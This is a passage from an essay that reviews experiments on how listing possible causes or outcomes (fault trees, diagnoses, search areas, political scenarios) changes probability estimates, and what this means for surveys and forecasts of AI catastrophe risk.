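It matters which of these explanations is right, because only availability implies that the missing causes have dropped out of the estimate altogether. If people were relying on credibility, giving the catch-all a small share would be sensible, because an expert's diagram usually does cover the main causes. The experimenters would have misled them by deleting some. If ambiguity were the full explanation, people would have thought of the missing causes but counted them under the wrong branch, so a total built up from all the branches would still include them.

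Russo and Kolzow gave participants cover stories that made the fault tree more or less credible. They also separately observed how people generated causes and how they sorted them into categories, to tell forgetting apart from misfiling. Availability was a broad threat to the estimates, and ambiguity made them worse when the tree's designer could not remove it. Participants had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree looks like, but Russo and Kolzow could not attribute any of the catch-all's shortfall to credibility.

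So the neglect is hard to justify as reasonable trust in the list, at least for the cover stories used in the experiments. Readers may trust a report from a respected safety agency more than a cover story in a psychology experiment, and might then have a better reason to give the catch-all a small share.

The mechanics' answers in the car study may contain an example of ambiguity. When the ignition branch was removed, the share they gave the fuel system rose from 9.6% to 22.9%, while the battery's share rose only from 41% to 48.3%. Ignition and fuel supply faults can both leave an engine turning over without starting, so some mechanics may have assigned ignition faults to the fuel system. With so few mechanics, the larger rise for the fuel system could also be due to chance.

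Knowledge of the subject seems to help, as one would expect if availability is a large part of the problem. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the domain were more accurate and less biased than those who knew less, but they also failed to adjust fully for the causes missing from the tree.

If people neglect causes because they don't think of them, an obvious remedy is to have them list some. Before dividing the 100 failures, a student with the short tree would write down every other way a car could fail to start. In a few minutes the student would probably think of the starter motor and the spark plugs, and could then judge the catch-all with those in mind.

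If the student gives each new cause its own line, though, the splitting effect may inflate their combined share. It seems safer to list them as examples under "all other problems" and give that category a single figure. This doesn't help with ambiguity, which requires clearer definitions of the branches, or with causes that the student can't think of even when asked.

The same caution applies to surveys that ask people to divide the risk of AI catastrophe among named scenarios and an "other" category. A small share for "other" may mean that respondents consider the list nearly complete, or that they thought of few other scenarios.

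### A patient with abdominal pain

Physicians also neglect unlisted causes, though less severely in the one case that can be compared with the car study. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a patient to 59 house officers (hospital physicians) at Stanford University. She was a 22-year-old actress who had had pain in her lower right abdomen for 12 hours and whose last normal period was four weeks earlier.

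A random half of the physicians gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that added appendicitis, pyelonephritis (a kidney infection) and pelvic inflammatory disease. Everyone knew the patient had only one condition, so the probabilities had to add up to 100%.

Physicians who saw the short list gave "none of the above" 50%. Those who saw the long list gave 69% to the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" combined. The first group therefore gave the catch-all 72% of what the second group gave the same possibilities. The equivalent figures in the car study were 30% and 37% for the two groups of students and 49% for the mechanics. Physicians may be better at allowing for unlisted causes, or the missing diagnoses may have been easier to think of than the missing car faults.

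Most of the share that the catch-all lost went to gastroenteritis, which physicians gave 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one. Subtracting the other shares from 100% leaves ectopic pregnancy with about 19% on the short list and about 15% on the long one. A physician with the short list would thus consider gastroenteritis much more likely than ectopic pregnancy, while a physician with the long list would consider them about equally likely. Neglecting the catch-all can distort comparisons among the named causes as well as their combined share.

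The physicians probably had not forgotten appendicitis, since pain in the lower right abdomen is its textbook symptom. Redelmeier and colleagues leave open whether the long list reminded physicians of diseases or made diseases they had already considered more prominent. There is no correct diagnosis to score the answers against, so the 50% may have been too low, or the long list may have pushed the 69% too high by giving the same possibilities four lines instead of one.

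### Outcomes that nobody could forget

Another of their experiments rules out forgetting almost entirely. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old retired farmer, in hospital with a heart attack, to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician judged the probability of only one of four outcomes, and these were the averages:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this admission | 14% |
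| Survives the admission but dies within one year | 26% |
| Lives for more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Survives for more than ten years | 69% |

The four outcomes cover every possibility and don't overlap, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. They added up to 164%, with a 95% confidence interval from 134% to 194%. The last two outcomes, in which the patient lives for at least another year, added up to 124% on their own.

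Physicians already know that a patient who leaves hospital might live for two years or for twelve. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the excess to attention, since the question highlighted one period and left the others as an unspecified alternative.

These judgments could be checked for accuracy as well as coherence, because the published medical literature reports how often the outcomes occur. All four average probabilities were higher than the published frequencies. In this case the specific outcomes were overestimated, so it would be wrong to read their probabilities as corrections of an earlier underestimate.

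A physician judging all four outcomes would presumably have noticed that the total was impossible and reduced some of the figures. But a research group that asks one specialist about pandemics, another about cyberattacks and a third about loss of control over AI systems repeats much the same arrangement as in Tel Aviv, and because the correct total is unknown, the group can't tell from the sum that the estimates are too high.

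Redelmeier and colleagues tested whether people overestimate any outcome they are asked about. They gave the same case to 149 fourth-year medical students at the University of Toronto. Half judged the chance that the farmer would survive his stay in hospital, and half judged the chance that he would die there. If being asked about an outcome inflated its estimate, the two averages should have summed to more than 100%. They were 78% and 21%, for a sum of 99% (confidence interval 94% to 104%). Asking about an outcome therefore does not inflate its estimate when there are only two possibilities and both are equally plain.

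The comparison is imperfect because experts judged the four outcomes and students judged the two. The students' judgments were coherent but inaccurate. Their two averages summed to nearly 100%, but their 21% for death in hospital was even further above the published frequency than the experts' 14%.

### From a list to a decision

A list can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient to 148 fourth-year medical students in Toronto. She was a 43-year-old journalist with a fever and a headache who took steroids for lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body. On examination, she had tenderness over her frontal sinuses. Half of the students then read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The others read a version that also named four more serious conditions, among them an infection inside the skull and a subdural haematoma, which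 is a bleed beneath the membrane around the brain.

Sinusitis does not normally call for a CAT scan of the head. Of the students who read the short sentence, 20% recommended one, compared with 32% of those who read the longer sentence. Both groups had the same facts about the patient. Unlike the shares assigned to causes of car failure, the students' answers did not have to add up to a fixed total, so this result is closer to the case of someone deciding whether a danger is serious enough to act on. The experiment can't show whether the extra scans were worthwhile. A patient with a weakened immune system might well need one.

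The longer sentence may have worked as a hint, since a student could reasonably suppose that somebody who mentions an infection inside the skull has a reason to suspect it. Redelmeier and colleagues consider a similar objection to their probability experiments, that asking about a possibility suggests it is not improbable. They reply that such a hint should have inflated both answers in the two-way test, and that the heart attack experts knew other physicians were judging other outcomes. They also cite nonmedical experiments in which the effect appeared even though participants knew the researchers had picked the hypothesis at random. These replies are convincing for the probability judgments but less so for the scan experiment, where the students read a ready-made list of diagnoses and may have taken it as advice.

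Redelmeier and colleagues know of no simple way to eliminate the effect. They advise physicians to unpack broad categories and compare possibilities at similar levels of specificity, instead of weighing one specific diagnosis against everything else. They also suggest that unpacking the alternatives to a favoured hypothesis could reduce overconfidence.

This advice means that a forecaster who is nearly certain a catastrophe won't happen should list the ways it could, and one who is nearly certain it will happen should list the ways people could prevent it.

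## Experiments on whether a list raises the total

Researchers have tested whether listing the ways something could happen changes people's estimates of its overall probability. They asked for that probability directly, without giving people a fixed total to divide among the causes. Some lists raised the estimates, some made no difference, and some lowered them.

### One judgment or a sum of several

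In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler found that people gave natural causes of death a higher probability when the questions named heart disease and cancer than when they mentioned only "natural causes". Researchers often cite this result, which appears to be evidence that reading a list makes people judge an outcome more likely.

That depends on whether people gave one probability for the whole list, "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes", or a separate probability for each item, which the experimenters then added up. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, describes the causes-of-death experiment as a comparison between single judgments, while other reviewers describe a sum of separate ones.

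A sum of estimates is a poor test of whether a list changes anyone's mind, because it may not be a figure that anyone believes. The physicians' estimates for a heart attack patient added up to 164%, but each physician had judged only one outcome, and none of them believed the total.

Asking how often something happens, instead of how probable it is, reduces the excess but doesn't remove it. Tversky and Koehler found that the sum of separate judgments exceeded the judgment of the whole by more when people gave probabilities than when they gave frequencies. But *Subadditivity in Memory for Personal Events* reports that people's estimates of how often specific events had happened in their own lives could add up to more than their estimate for the broader category, even when those events made up only part of it.

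Better evidence comes from two experiments that Rottenstreich and Tversky published in 1997, in which each person made a single judgment. One group read about a criminal trial and judged the probability that it would not end in a guilty verdict. Another group judged the probability of "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury", which covers the same outcomes, and gave a higher probability. This is probably because someone thinking about the alternatives to a guilty verdict may forget that juries can fail to agree. People also gave homicide a higher probability when it was described as homicide by an acquaintance or a stranger.

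Listing possibilities did not reliably raise single probability judgments. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) point out in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted a rise three times and observed it twice.

In *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), unpacking increased people's estimates of the carbon dioxide emissions from travel but had no direct effect on switching to a different way of travelling. Emissions are a quantity, not a probability, so this is only indirect evidence about catastrophe forecasts.

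### A hunter missing in the woods

Hill's own experiment, about searches for people lost in the wilderness, resembles the work of risk analysts more closely than the questions about trials and homicides do. Search planners draw a search area on a map, divide it into segments, and give each segment a probability of containing the lost person. They also give a probability to the "rest of the world", a catch-all for everywhere outside the area, which nobody searches until the planners extend the boundary. According to Hill, when searchers fail to find someone in a reasonable time, the most common reason is that the person had left the search area and the planners were too slow to extend it.

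Hill recruited 32 men at a search and rescue conference. They had planned an average of 26 searches each (range 1 to 200). Each man saw a map of a forest where a 27-year-old deer hunter had gone missing. The search area covered 29 square kilometres and was bounded mostly by water. The men judged the probability that the hunter was inside the area and the probability that he was outside it.

Sixteen of the planners then gave a probability to each of five ways the hunter could have left the search area. Two were trails that crossed the boundary, and two were stretches that searchers had marked only with tape. The last covered the start of the trail and any exit that nobody had identified. The other 16 planners instead gave probabilities to five segments inside the search area. Everyone then judged the overall chances of "inside" and "outside" again.

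| What the planners unpacked | First judgment of the whole | Sum of the five parts | Second judgment of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hunter is outside the area | 19% | 72% | 22% |
| The hunter is inside the area | 81% | 107% | 85% |

Planners who considered the exits raised their estimate for "outside" by about three percentage points. Those who considered the segments lowered theirs from 16% to 14%. The difference between these changes was statistically significant (p = 0.038).

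In the middle column, the probabilities that the 16 planners gave for the five exits add up to 72%, but when asked directly, the same planners put the chance that the hunter had left at 22%. For that last question, they were asked to think again about the overall chance, with no mention of the sum. If a risk analyst had added the five probabilities, the list would have appeared to nearly quadruple the estimate, when it had hardly changed what the planners thought.

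The three-point rise is weaker evidence than the p-value makes it look. Only half of the 16 planners who considered the exits raised their estimate. The significance test also compares them with people who had thought about reasons to look inside the area, so part of the difference comes from the fall in that group's estimates. Hill had no group that simply answered the same question twice, which would have shown how much estimates change without a prompt to consider reasons.

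Of the 16 more experienced planners, 8 became more confident in whichever possibility they had unpacked, compared with 3 of the 16 less experienced planners. That difference could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that experts are immune to this effect.

Hill's design closely resembles risk practice because of the order of its steps. In most of these experiments, one group sees the packed description and a different group sees the list. Hill's planners gave a total, worked through a list that ended with a catch-all, and then revised their total, as a forecaster with a fault tree would. They also had to judge the event from partial evidence, and in a real search their answer would affect a decision.

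The arithmetic of searching shows when such a revision would matter. Planners update their probabilities after each search that finds nobody. For a search of the whole area, the rule is

new P(outside) = P(outside) / (1 − d × P(inside))

where d is the probability that the search would have found the hunter if he was there. If d is 0.5, each fruitless search doubles the odds that he is outside. Planners who start at 5% need five such searches before "outside" becomes the more likely possibility. Planners who start at 20% reach even odds after two. A list that raised the estimate from 5% to 20% could therefore save days. The rise that Hill observed would do much less, since after two searches a starting point of 19% has become 48% and a starting point of 22% has become 53%.

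Hill notes that search software can rescale separate probabilities that add up to too much, but can't undo a change in what the planners believe about the whole. He suggests that half of a planning team could unpack the search area while the other half unpacks the ways of leaving it. The hunter was fictional, so the experiment can't show whether 19% or 22% was the better estimate. Hill also worries that too much attention to the exits could make searchers abandon the right area too early.

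### When the named cases are far-fetched

In an earlier experiment that Hadjichristidis and colleagues describe, students gave "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" a lower probability than "death from a natural cause". Naming two minor causes that are not among the first people think of lowered the estimate, even though the category still included more obvious causes such as heart disease and cancer.

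Their 2001 study tested why this happens by asking 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States eight questions each. One question was about Sarah, an energetic and happy eight-year-old who loves playing with her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Others judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". Sarah might well hate tarantulas, but probably not horses.

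Across the questions, the average estimate was 56.2 when the question named no example, 57.3 when it named a likely one, and 44.6 when it named an unlikely one. The first two averages are practically the same, but the fall of nearly 12 points with an unlikely example is incoherent, because a child who hates any type of pet fits all three descriptions.

The students might have taken "horses or some other types of pets" to mean only large, friendly animals. To make this less likely, the researchers stated the alternative each time, which for Sarah was "loving all pets". A student who skimmed the question could still have misunderstood it.

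Two more groups of students studied a list of words for a minute, expecting a memory test, and then answered the questions that named no examples. One group's list included likely examples, such as tarantulas, and the other's included unlikely ones, such as horses. Their average estimates were 55.1 and 55.0, so having an unlikely example fresh in memory made no difference. Estimates fell only when the question itself named an unlikely example.

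If this holds for catastrophes, forecasters who read about strange scenarios in the morning and answer a plain question in the afternoon may give the usual answer, while those whose questionnaire lists the scenarios may give a lower one. But a word on a list is a much weaker reminder than a report that explains how a disaster could unfold, so the result might be different if forecasters read such reports.

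One explanation for the fall is that people average the evidence for the cases they consider instead of adding it up, as participants in Carlson and Yates's experiments seemed to do. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that whether people average depends on what they base their judgment on. They cite a study by Rottenstreich, Brenner and Sood about Linda, an outspoken, socially conscious single woman. Participants found more support for Linda being a journalist than for her being "a journalist or a realtor". This didn't happen with questions about a randomly chosen American.

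People judge Linda by how well she resembles a journalist, and a poor match weakens that impression, whereas for a random American they think about how many journalists and realtors there are, and the two groups together are obviously larger than one. A forecaster with no past cases to count may have to judge an AI catastrophe more as people judge Linda, by asking how well the present situation fits a story. Adding an implausible pathway could then lower the estimate, even though it can't lower the true probability.

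Weak evidence can also make separate judgments add up to too little. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999), whom Hadjichristidis and colleagues cite, found pairs of alternatives whose probabilities added up to less than 100% when people had little support for either. Judging a catastrophe part by part therefore usually inflates the total, but not always.

The most cited demonstration that a list can lower an estimate is *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004). It used questions such as how likely a businessman was to do business with a European country. Naming typical cases had no effect on the estimate, while naming atypical ones lowered it. Rottenstreich had also helped to find the increases reported in 1997.

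Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai explain in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* that Sloman and colleagues also considered how strong the evidence for each atypical case was. People gave "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" a lower probability as a cause of death than "a disease", because the named illnesses displaced deadlier ones they would have thought of on their own. An atypical case that is better supported than the ones it displaces should instead raise the estimate, and the 2004 experiments also confirmed this.

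For example, someone who pictures a robot army when they hear "AI catastrophe" might raise their estimate after reading about a faulty control system that shuts down a power grid, which is a less typical example but easier to believe.

### Similar cases and varied ones

In their later work, Hadjichristidis and colleagues tested whether the mix of cases on a list matters when the cases are equally typical and equally well supported. They asked about the chance that a randomly chosen Italian businessman would travel to a European city in the next month. One version of the question listed Warsaw, Budapest and Prague, followed by "some other European city". Another listed Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. The researchers had used pilot studies to match the cities, so that Marseilles was about as typical and as likely a destination as Budapest, and Helsinki as Prague.

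In four experiments with 1,115 participants, people gave higher probabilities when the examples were varied. A likely reason is that each city brings its neighbours to mind. Someone who reads "Warsaw" may already think of Budapest and Prague, so listing them adds little, whereas Marseilles may suggest Genoa and Helsinki may suggest Stockholm. Another possibility is that people who see three eastern cities think the question is about Eastern Europe. The researchers again stated the alternative, "not travelling to any European city", to discourage that reading, and used one of the experiments to test it.

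The smallest of the four experiments is the most useful for judging whether lists raise the total, because it also included a plain question without examples. Its 86 Italian participants each answered 12 questions. The average for the plain questions was above the average for similar examples and below the average for varied ones. This is weak evidence at best, because each group had only 26 to 30 people and there was no advance prediction of where the plain questions would fall. But it suggests that two lists of the same length and quality could move an estimate in opposite directions.

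In a list of AI risks, ten kinds of cyberattack would be like ten cities in Eastern Europe. A shorter list with one cyberattack, one engineered pandemic and one accident with an automated weapon might remind readers of more unlisted pathways. It would also make them less likely to read "AI catastrophe" as "catastrophic cyberattack".

### Causes with their probabilities attached

Risk reports often print a probability beside each cause. Karmarkar and Kupor, in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, tested how this affects readers' sense of the total. They recruited 390 people online and analysed the answers of the 376 who passed an attention check. Everyone read that each person had a 58% chance of getting a flea bite that causes a new bacterial infection. One group read that a single type of flea was responsible. Another read the names of seven types that could cause it. The third group read the same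 seven names with a probability for each, such as 8%, adding up to 58%.

Karmarkar and Kupor correctly predicted that naming the causes would make infection seem more likely and that adding their small probabilities would make it seem less likely. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating was 56 with only one flea, 61 with seven named fleas, and 48 with seven named fleas and their probabilities. The same pattern appeared in a later experiment with 601 people about a medicine that causes headaches. Other experiments compared only the single cause with the list that included probabilities.

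| Outcome and total probability | Causes on the longer list | Single cause | Causes named | Causes with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection, 58% | 7 fleas | 56 | 61 | 48 |
| Headache, 58% | 9 proteins | 59 | 66 | 54 |
| Effect on the immune system, 70% | 6 proteins | 76 | – | 72 |
| Allergic reaction, 86% | 2 pollens | 77 | – | 70 |
| Harm from too little vitamin B12, 96% | 21 proteins | 79 | – | 54 |

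The figures in the last three columns measure how likely an outcome felt to participants, not what probability they assigned to it. Participants answered by moving a slider with no numbers on it between "Not likely at all" and "Extremely likely". They had also read the total probability in every experiment in the table except the one on vitamin B12, where the group with 21 separate probabilities had to add them up to get 96%. Someone who left the slider at 48 may have known that the chance was 58% and felt that this was not very likely. A forecaster who has to type a percentage might respond differently, and nobody can tell that forecaster the true total first.

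The effect also appeared in one supplementary experiment that left out the total, which is closer to the forecaster's position. The experiment used the wording of a US National Institutes of Health factsheet on Alzheimer's disease, which gives separate probabilities for different causes without adding them up.

Two causes are enough to produce the effect. In another experiment, 308 people read about a medicine that caused headaches. Some read that one protein caused headaches in 70% of patients. The others read about the same protein and a second one that caused headaches in an additional 0.001%. The second medicine was very slightly more likely to cause a headache, but its average rating was 6.9 on a scale of 0 to 10, compared with 7.5 for the first. In a separate test, ratings did not differ when people read only the totals, 70% and 70.001%, so the tiny probability of the added cause must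 have lowered the rating.

This result is a problem for anyone who wants a complete list, because an analyst who adds an unlikely pathway, with an honest estimate of its probability, could leave readers less worried than before.

Individual answers differed widely from the averages. In the flea experiment, answers varied about twice as much in the group that saw seven probabilities as in the group that saw one flea. That fits the later finding that a few very low answers account for at least part of the effect. Some participants who gave these answers may have taken "8%" to mean 8% of the 58%.

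Karmarkar and Kupor also asked people to write down their thoughts while judging the risk of a headache. On average, 16% of the thoughts in the group with numbers were about why a headache was unlikely, compared with 10% in each of the other two groups. So the numbers seem to prompt people to think of reasons for doubt. However, the researchers asked participants to label each thought as being about why the headache was likely, why it was unlikely, or neither, which may have hinted at the study's hypothesis.

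The effect extended to people's behavior. In the vitamin experiment, 43.5% of those who saw the 21 separate probabilities asked where they could buy vitamin B12, compared with 50.5% of those who saw a single cause. In another experiment, people could order up to 10 grams of a spice that supposedly prevented the flea infection, and those who saw nine separate probabilities ordered 0.7 grams less on average.

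Hill's planners also worked with small probabilities, but their estimate for "outside" went up. One difference is that they chose the numbers themselves. Another is that their numbers were not small compared with the total. The five exits averaged about 14% each, and the planners had initially given all five together 19%. A flea at 8% looks much weaker beside a total of 58%. If that comparison drives the effect, forecasters who work out their own probabilities for each pathway may be less prone to it than people who later read their report.

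### What decides the direction

The choice with the largest effect is whether to ask for one total or add up separate answers. This choice moved the figure for Hill's planners by 50 points, while the list itself moved their direct estimate by three. When an organisation reports that a list of pathways led to a much higher probability of catastrophe, it is worth checking whether any forecaster gave that probability as an answer or somebody calculated it from the parts.

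For a single judgment, whether a list raises or lowers the estimate depends on what it contains and how the items are presented. Listing a hung jury raised the estimate because it was a plausible outcome that people tend to forget. Listing tarantulas made no difference, presumably because people had already thought of something like them, and listing horses lowered the estimate because they were a poor example. Printing a small probability beside each cause can make a list lower an estimate it would otherwise have raised.

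A serious list of AI catastrophes has features that should have opposite effects on readers' estimates of the total risk. It covers varied pathways, including some that readers will have forgotten, which should raise their estimates. It also includes far-fetched pathways for completeness and may give each a low probability, which should lower their estimates. None of the experiments above varied all of these features at once, so we can't confidently predict from them whether such a list would raise or lower the total.

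Someone running a survey can measure the effect by asking forecasters for the total as a typed percentage before and after the list, with a comparison group that answers twice without seeing a list. They can then show each forecaster the sum of their separate answers and ask which figure the forecaster stands by. Hill's planners, faced with a sum of 72% and a total of 22%, would have had to decide whether they had overestimated the individual exits or underestimated the chance that the hunter was gone.

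## Whether lists make forecasts more accurate

Nobody can score the estimates of Hill's planners, because their hunter was fictional. To find out whether lists improve forecasts, researchers need questions with known answers and a way to score probabilities against them. A common scoring method is the Brier score. For each possible outcome, the scorer subtracts 1 from the forecast probability if the outcome occurred, or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares, and it ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. In an example from *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), a forecaster who puts an event at 90% scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

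### Scenarios for Canada and Japan

The best-known evidence against lists comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who scored political experts' forecasts over about twenty years. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he tested a method that consultants sell to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. Clients imagine a wide range of futures and write a full story for each, including the forces that could cause it. Tetlock had experts do this for the possible break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy.

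According to the economics website Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards every outcome seemed more likely to them, and for Canada the average expert's answers added up to 158%. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. Tetlock argues that the exercise turns a vague idea, "Canada disintegrates", into vivid stories in which Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay close to Ontario and Alberta seeks closer ties with the United States. While people are thinking about these stories, they find it hard to keep the other possibilities in mind.

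Tetlock divides experts into "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own, and "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory. Foxes usually forecast better, but the exercise most misled foxes who specialised in the topic. Hedgehogs scoffed at scenarios that didn't fit their theories, and their scores stayed the same while the foxes' scores got worse, according to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. LeCompte, in a review of *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that imagining a scenario raised experts' estimates of its probability more if it involved a change from the status quo, and that extra detail raised them further. Someone recruiting forecasters to judge a list of AI catastrophes would probably look for well-informed, open-minded people, who seem to be the most likely to be misled.

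The evidence that accuracy fell is weaker than the evidence that the probabilities stopped adding up to 100%. LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy "limited", and it depends a good deal on what happened to two countries. The table shows invented answers for one expert, chosen so that the probabilities after the exercise add up to 158%.

| | Before the exercise | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|
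| Canada stays together | 70% | 79% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest stays together | 20% | 47% |
| Canada breaks up further | 10% | 32% |
| Brier score if Canada stays together | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Brier score if only Quebec leaves | 1.14 | 1.01 |
| Brier score if Canada breaks up further | 1.34 | 1.31 |

This expert's score got much worse because Canada stayed together. If Quebec had left, the same exercise would have improved the score.

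Tetlock's study gives a better reason to expect scenarios of political change to reduce accuracy. LeCompte reports that people in the study generally overestimated the probability that the status quo would change. They also overestimated the probability of rare events, and experts made both errors to a greater degree than well-informed people from other fields. If forecasters already expect too much change, an exercise that makes change seem even more likely should make their forecasts less accurate over many questions, whatever happens in Canada.

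Forecasters seem to overestimate specific political dangers too. Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* compares experts' forecasts, an average of 254 per event, with outcomes for 69 events that would be bad for democracy, such as election disputes that lead to violence in which more than ten people die. The experts' probabilities were higher than the rate at which the events occurred. Nobody compared the forecasts with answers to a packed question such as "will something bad happen to democracy?", so the cause may be general pessimism rather than the specific wording. Either way, adding up these experts' probabilities for a list of dangers would have overestimated the expected number of bad events.

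### Teaching forecasters to use scenarios

Mellers and colleagues, including Tetlock, had much more data on accuracy. They took part in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, and ran randomised experiments within it. In the first year, they assigned volunteers to no training, scenario training or probability training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Participants then answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would stop being Italy's prime minister before 2012. The first year's scores covered 85 questions.

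The scenario course taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. The probability course taught them to look for similar past cases, average estimates from several sources and avoid errors such as overconfidence. People with scenario training were more accurate than people with no training, and people with probability training were the most accurate.

Scenario training helped mostly when a question first opened. For questions open at least a month, Mellers and colleagues report scores for people who worked alone, people who saw others' forecasts, and people in teams. Averaged across the three groups, scenario training improved the Brier score by 0.04 in the first week, but by less than 0.01 in the middle two weeks or the last week. Probability training improved it by nearly 0.06 in the first week and by 0.04 in both later periods. Perhaps imagining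 more possibilities helps most before any news arrives. That would be encouraging for catastrophe forecasts, which must be made without such news, but probability training, which taught people to look up similar cases, helped more even in the first week.

It is hard to say why scenario training helped here when Tetlock's scenario exercises apparently did harm. One likely reason is that the course included warnings about the errors his experts had made: predicting too much change, inventing incoherent scenarios, and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. These warnings might account for the whole benefit, since no group received them without the advice to imagine more futures.

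The participants also learned a general method they could apply to dozens of questions, whereas Tetlock's experts spent their effort on detailed stories about one country. A short list of possibilities may be less distracting than stories. If so, forecasters should list the ways an AI catastrophe could happen in a line each, check the total, and look for comparable cases before anyone writes a narrative. Nobody has tested this sequence in the tournament or the scenario exercises, but it at least avoids what seems to have misled the experts.

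### When people start out too optimistic

The main evidence for lists comes from estimates of how long tasks take. People usually underestimate this even for familiar tasks, an error called the planning fallacy. As Moher recounts in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, Kruger and Evans found in 2004 that people gave longer estimates after breaking a task into its steps, which reduced the error. Drawing on support theory, Moher explains that people who think about a task as a whole may leave out some of its steps.

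Later studies are less encouraging. Huang (2021) randomly assigned online workers to two surveys and found no evidence that unpacking a to-do list reduced the planning fallacy. Carney (2023) found that unpacking lengthened people's estimates only when the uncertainty was aleatory, meaning it came from chance rather than missing knowledge. Carney had not yet compared the estimates with how long the projects took.

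Even if the original result holds up, people may not have learned anything about the task by making the list. Suppose a job takes ten days. Someone who guesses six days, then eight after listing the steps, has halved the error. But if people nearly always guess too low, anything that raises their guesses will help, including a rule to add two days to every estimate. The same increase would make a correct guess of ten days two days too high.

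Lists also suit estimates of how long a task will take. If the steps happen one after another, the total time is the sum of their times, so remembering a forgotten step adds to the estimate. Many plans omit necessary steps, and few include steps that won't be needed. A list of pathways to catastrophe is different because each pathway has only a small chance of happening, and the forecaster has to judge that chance as well as remember the pathway.

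The tasks in a project are more like the steps in a single pathway than a list of alternatives. If a project has five necessary steps, each with an independent 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A manager who thinks about the steps should become less confident in the schedule. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who lists the five steps that an AI system would need to complete to escape human control should become less confident that it will succeed. The planning studies therefore don't give forecasters reason to expect that unpacking will always correct their estimates upwards.

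Unpacking seems to have mixed effects on judgments about the past. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to remember their earlier forecasts as more accurate than they were. Researchers can measure this hindsight bias exactly if they have kept the original forecasts. LeCompte reports that some scenario exercises, which asked experts to think about conditions that existed before the outcome, moved the experts' memories part of the way back to their original forecasts. When the experts imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to significantly more than 100%, and foxes were especially prone to this.

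Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that hedgehogs, experts strongly committed to a general theory, were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. For example, an expert who believes that nuclear deterrence made the Cold War safe may dismiss every story about a near-miss. A list of documented near-misses could help correct that expert's view. A fox who already takes near-misses seriously may instead need to hear about the safeguards that worked. Researchers can check whether each expert's probabilities are coherent, but they cannot tell which expert is closer to the truth, because history cannot be rerun to see how often it would have ended in war.

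### Making the numbers add up

When a forecaster's probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100%, an analyst can rescale them. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and a forecaster gives them 40%, 50% and 60%. These add up to 150%, so the analyst divides each by 1.5 and gets 27%, 33% and 40%. The total is now 100%, and the third outcome is still one and a half times as likely as the first.

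In this case, rescaling improves the forecast whichever outcome occurs. The Brier score falls from 0.97 to 0.81 if the first outcome occurs, from 0.77 to 0.68 if the second does, and from 0.57 to 0.54 if the third does. Rescaling doesn't always help. If the original answers were 98%, 10% and 10%, dividing by 1.18 would cut the first to 83%, and the score would get worse if that outcome occurred.

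A safer method is to subtract the same amount from each answer. The 150% exceeds 100% by 50 points, so each of the three answers loses 16.7 points. This always lowers the Brier score. To see why, call the forecast for each outcome minus its result (1 or 0) the error. Since the results always add up to 1, the errors always add up to the excess, whichever outcome occurs. If there are n answers and each loses k, which is the average error, the sum of the squared errors falls by

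n × k²

With three answers and k = 0.167, the score improves by 0.083. If an answer would drop below zero, the analyst sets it to zero and subtracts the remainder from the others. So making probabilities coherent does, in one sense, make them more accurate, and the analyst doesn't need to know the outcome to do it.

But rescaling doesn't necessarily undo the effect of a misleading list. The invented expert on Canada gave 79%, 47% and 32% after the scenario exercise. Dividing by 1.58 turns these into 50%, 30% and 20%. Since Canada has not broken up, the rescaled answers score 0.38, compared with 0.37 before rescaling and 0.14 before the exercise. Subtracting equal amounts gives 0.26, which is better but still nearly twice the original score. The exercise changed the relative likelihoods the expert assigned to the outcomes, and neither method can recover the original ones.

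Tetlock's experts seem to have faced this choice. LeCompte reports that when they saw their logical errors, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original probabilities, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had reached during the exercise. Both repairs make the probabilities coherent, but in the example the hedgehogs' repair would return the score to 0.14, while the foxes' would leave it at around 0.38.

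Rescaling is even less help with the total probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster considers three pathways that can't happen together and gives them 4%, 5% and 6%, then separately gives "no catastrophe" 95%. If the three pathways cover every catastrophe, the four answers should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%. An analyst could repair them in several ways:

| Repair | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
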